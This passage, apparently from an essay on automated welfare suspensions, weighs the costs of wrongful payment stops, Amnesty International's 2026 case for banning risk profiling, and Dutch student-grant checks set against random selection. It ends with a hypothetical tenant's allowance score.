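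Critics can also say that notice helps fraudsters, who may use the time to invent evidence. With a weekly benefit, though, an ineligible person can take at most four weeks' money during four weeks' notice. The risk is greater when someone uses a stolen identity to claim £2,000 at once. If the agency is 90% sure of the fraud, stopping the payment is better unless a wrongful stop would do more than £18,000 of harm. In such a case, the agency should stop the payment immediately and hear the claimant within days.

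More troublingly, officials may take less care if they believe they can reverse any mistake. The State Department's plan to revoke visas first and resolve the issues later depended on this belief. HMRC told auditors that it usually suspended payments immediately in similar small-scale enquiries, and it kept doing so when it expanded the scheme to thousands of families.

Suppose 5% of an agency's payment suspensions are wrong and each mistake does £500 of harm, an average of £25 per suspension. The agency then introduces quick reversals, which reduce the harm from each mistake to £100, but its staff become careless and 30% of suspensions are wrong. The average harm rises to £30 per suspension, so claimants are worse off.

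To discourage this, an agency could count every wrongful exclusion as a failure, even one it reversed the next day. It could also pay people a fixed sum for each day they went without their money, so that delays cost the agency money. The Otago Daily Times reported that New Zealand's law did not authorise compensation, so the people affected received only the arrears they were owed, nearly $3,000 in some cases.

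### Amnesty International's case for a ban

Some critics think better safeguards are the wrong aim. In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, even where a person makes the final decision. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a rule, and objects to judging them by the past behaviour of people similar to them.

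Past discrimination affects where people live, what jobs they get and how often officials investigate them, so Amnesty argues that a model trained on such records will pick out people from disadvantaged groups more often. Removing race or nationality from the data does not solve this, because many other entries correlate with them. Human rights law permits such unequal treatment only with an objective and reasonable justification. Amnesty thinks governments cannot provide one, because a correlation does not show that a trait leads to fraud, and because these systems wrongly flag so many people.

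Amnesty adds that human review comes too late, because the agency has already treated the person as a suspect by selecting her. Officials also find more violations in the groups they check most, and developers may use those results to train the next model.

This is a serious objection to relying on reversibility. A city could restore every wrongly stopped allowance within a day and still stop immigrants' allowances five times as often as other people's. Those tenants would get their money back, but they would have to prove their innocence far more often than their neighbours. An agency therefore has to test a profile for discrimination before using it, even if it can correct mistakes quickly.

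Amnesty's claim that risk profiling does not work is less convincing. One of its examples is a Dutch system for checking student grants. Checks found incorrect claims among 28% to 39% of the students the system selected, compared with under 4% of those selected at random. Amnesty replies that a method wrong about more than 60% of the people it selects cannot be called effective, and that the comparison ignores who those people are. The education ministry eventually concluded that the system was discriminatory.

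Random selection, which Amnesty suggests as an alternative, would also subject innocent students to checks. At the profile's best rate, officials would check 1,000 students to find 390 incorrect claims, and the other 610 students would be innocent. With random selection, they would have to check about 10,500 students to find the same number, and more than 10,000 of those students would be innocent. If they made only 1,000 random checks, they would find fewer than 40 incorrect claims.

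Amnesty accepts that equal treatment may cost more but holds that saving money cannot justify discrimination. A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism also recommended random selection in May 2026, and found little convincing evidence that profiling is more efficient. Whether to select people at random depends partly on what the check involves. Equal treatment might justify asking ten times as many students a single question, but sending investigators to ten times as many homes would be much harder to defend.

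A ban would also leave many automated exclusions in place. Amnesty does not count a check as risk profiling if it is based on a fact about the individual, such as a difference between the income she declares and the income her employer reports, though it wants governments to test such checks for indirect discrimination. New Zealand's suspensions followed from a yearly deadline, and HMRC's enquiries began with claimants' own travel records, so the ban might not have prevented either.

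In Ines's city, the ban would remove the 25 points for a recent change of address, which depend on how other tenants behaved. Her score would fall from 75 to 50, below the threshold of 70, and she would keep her allowance. But the city could still question every tenant whose declared and recorded incomes differ. Its letter would go to her old flat, and she would lose the allowance unless someone rang the laundry first.
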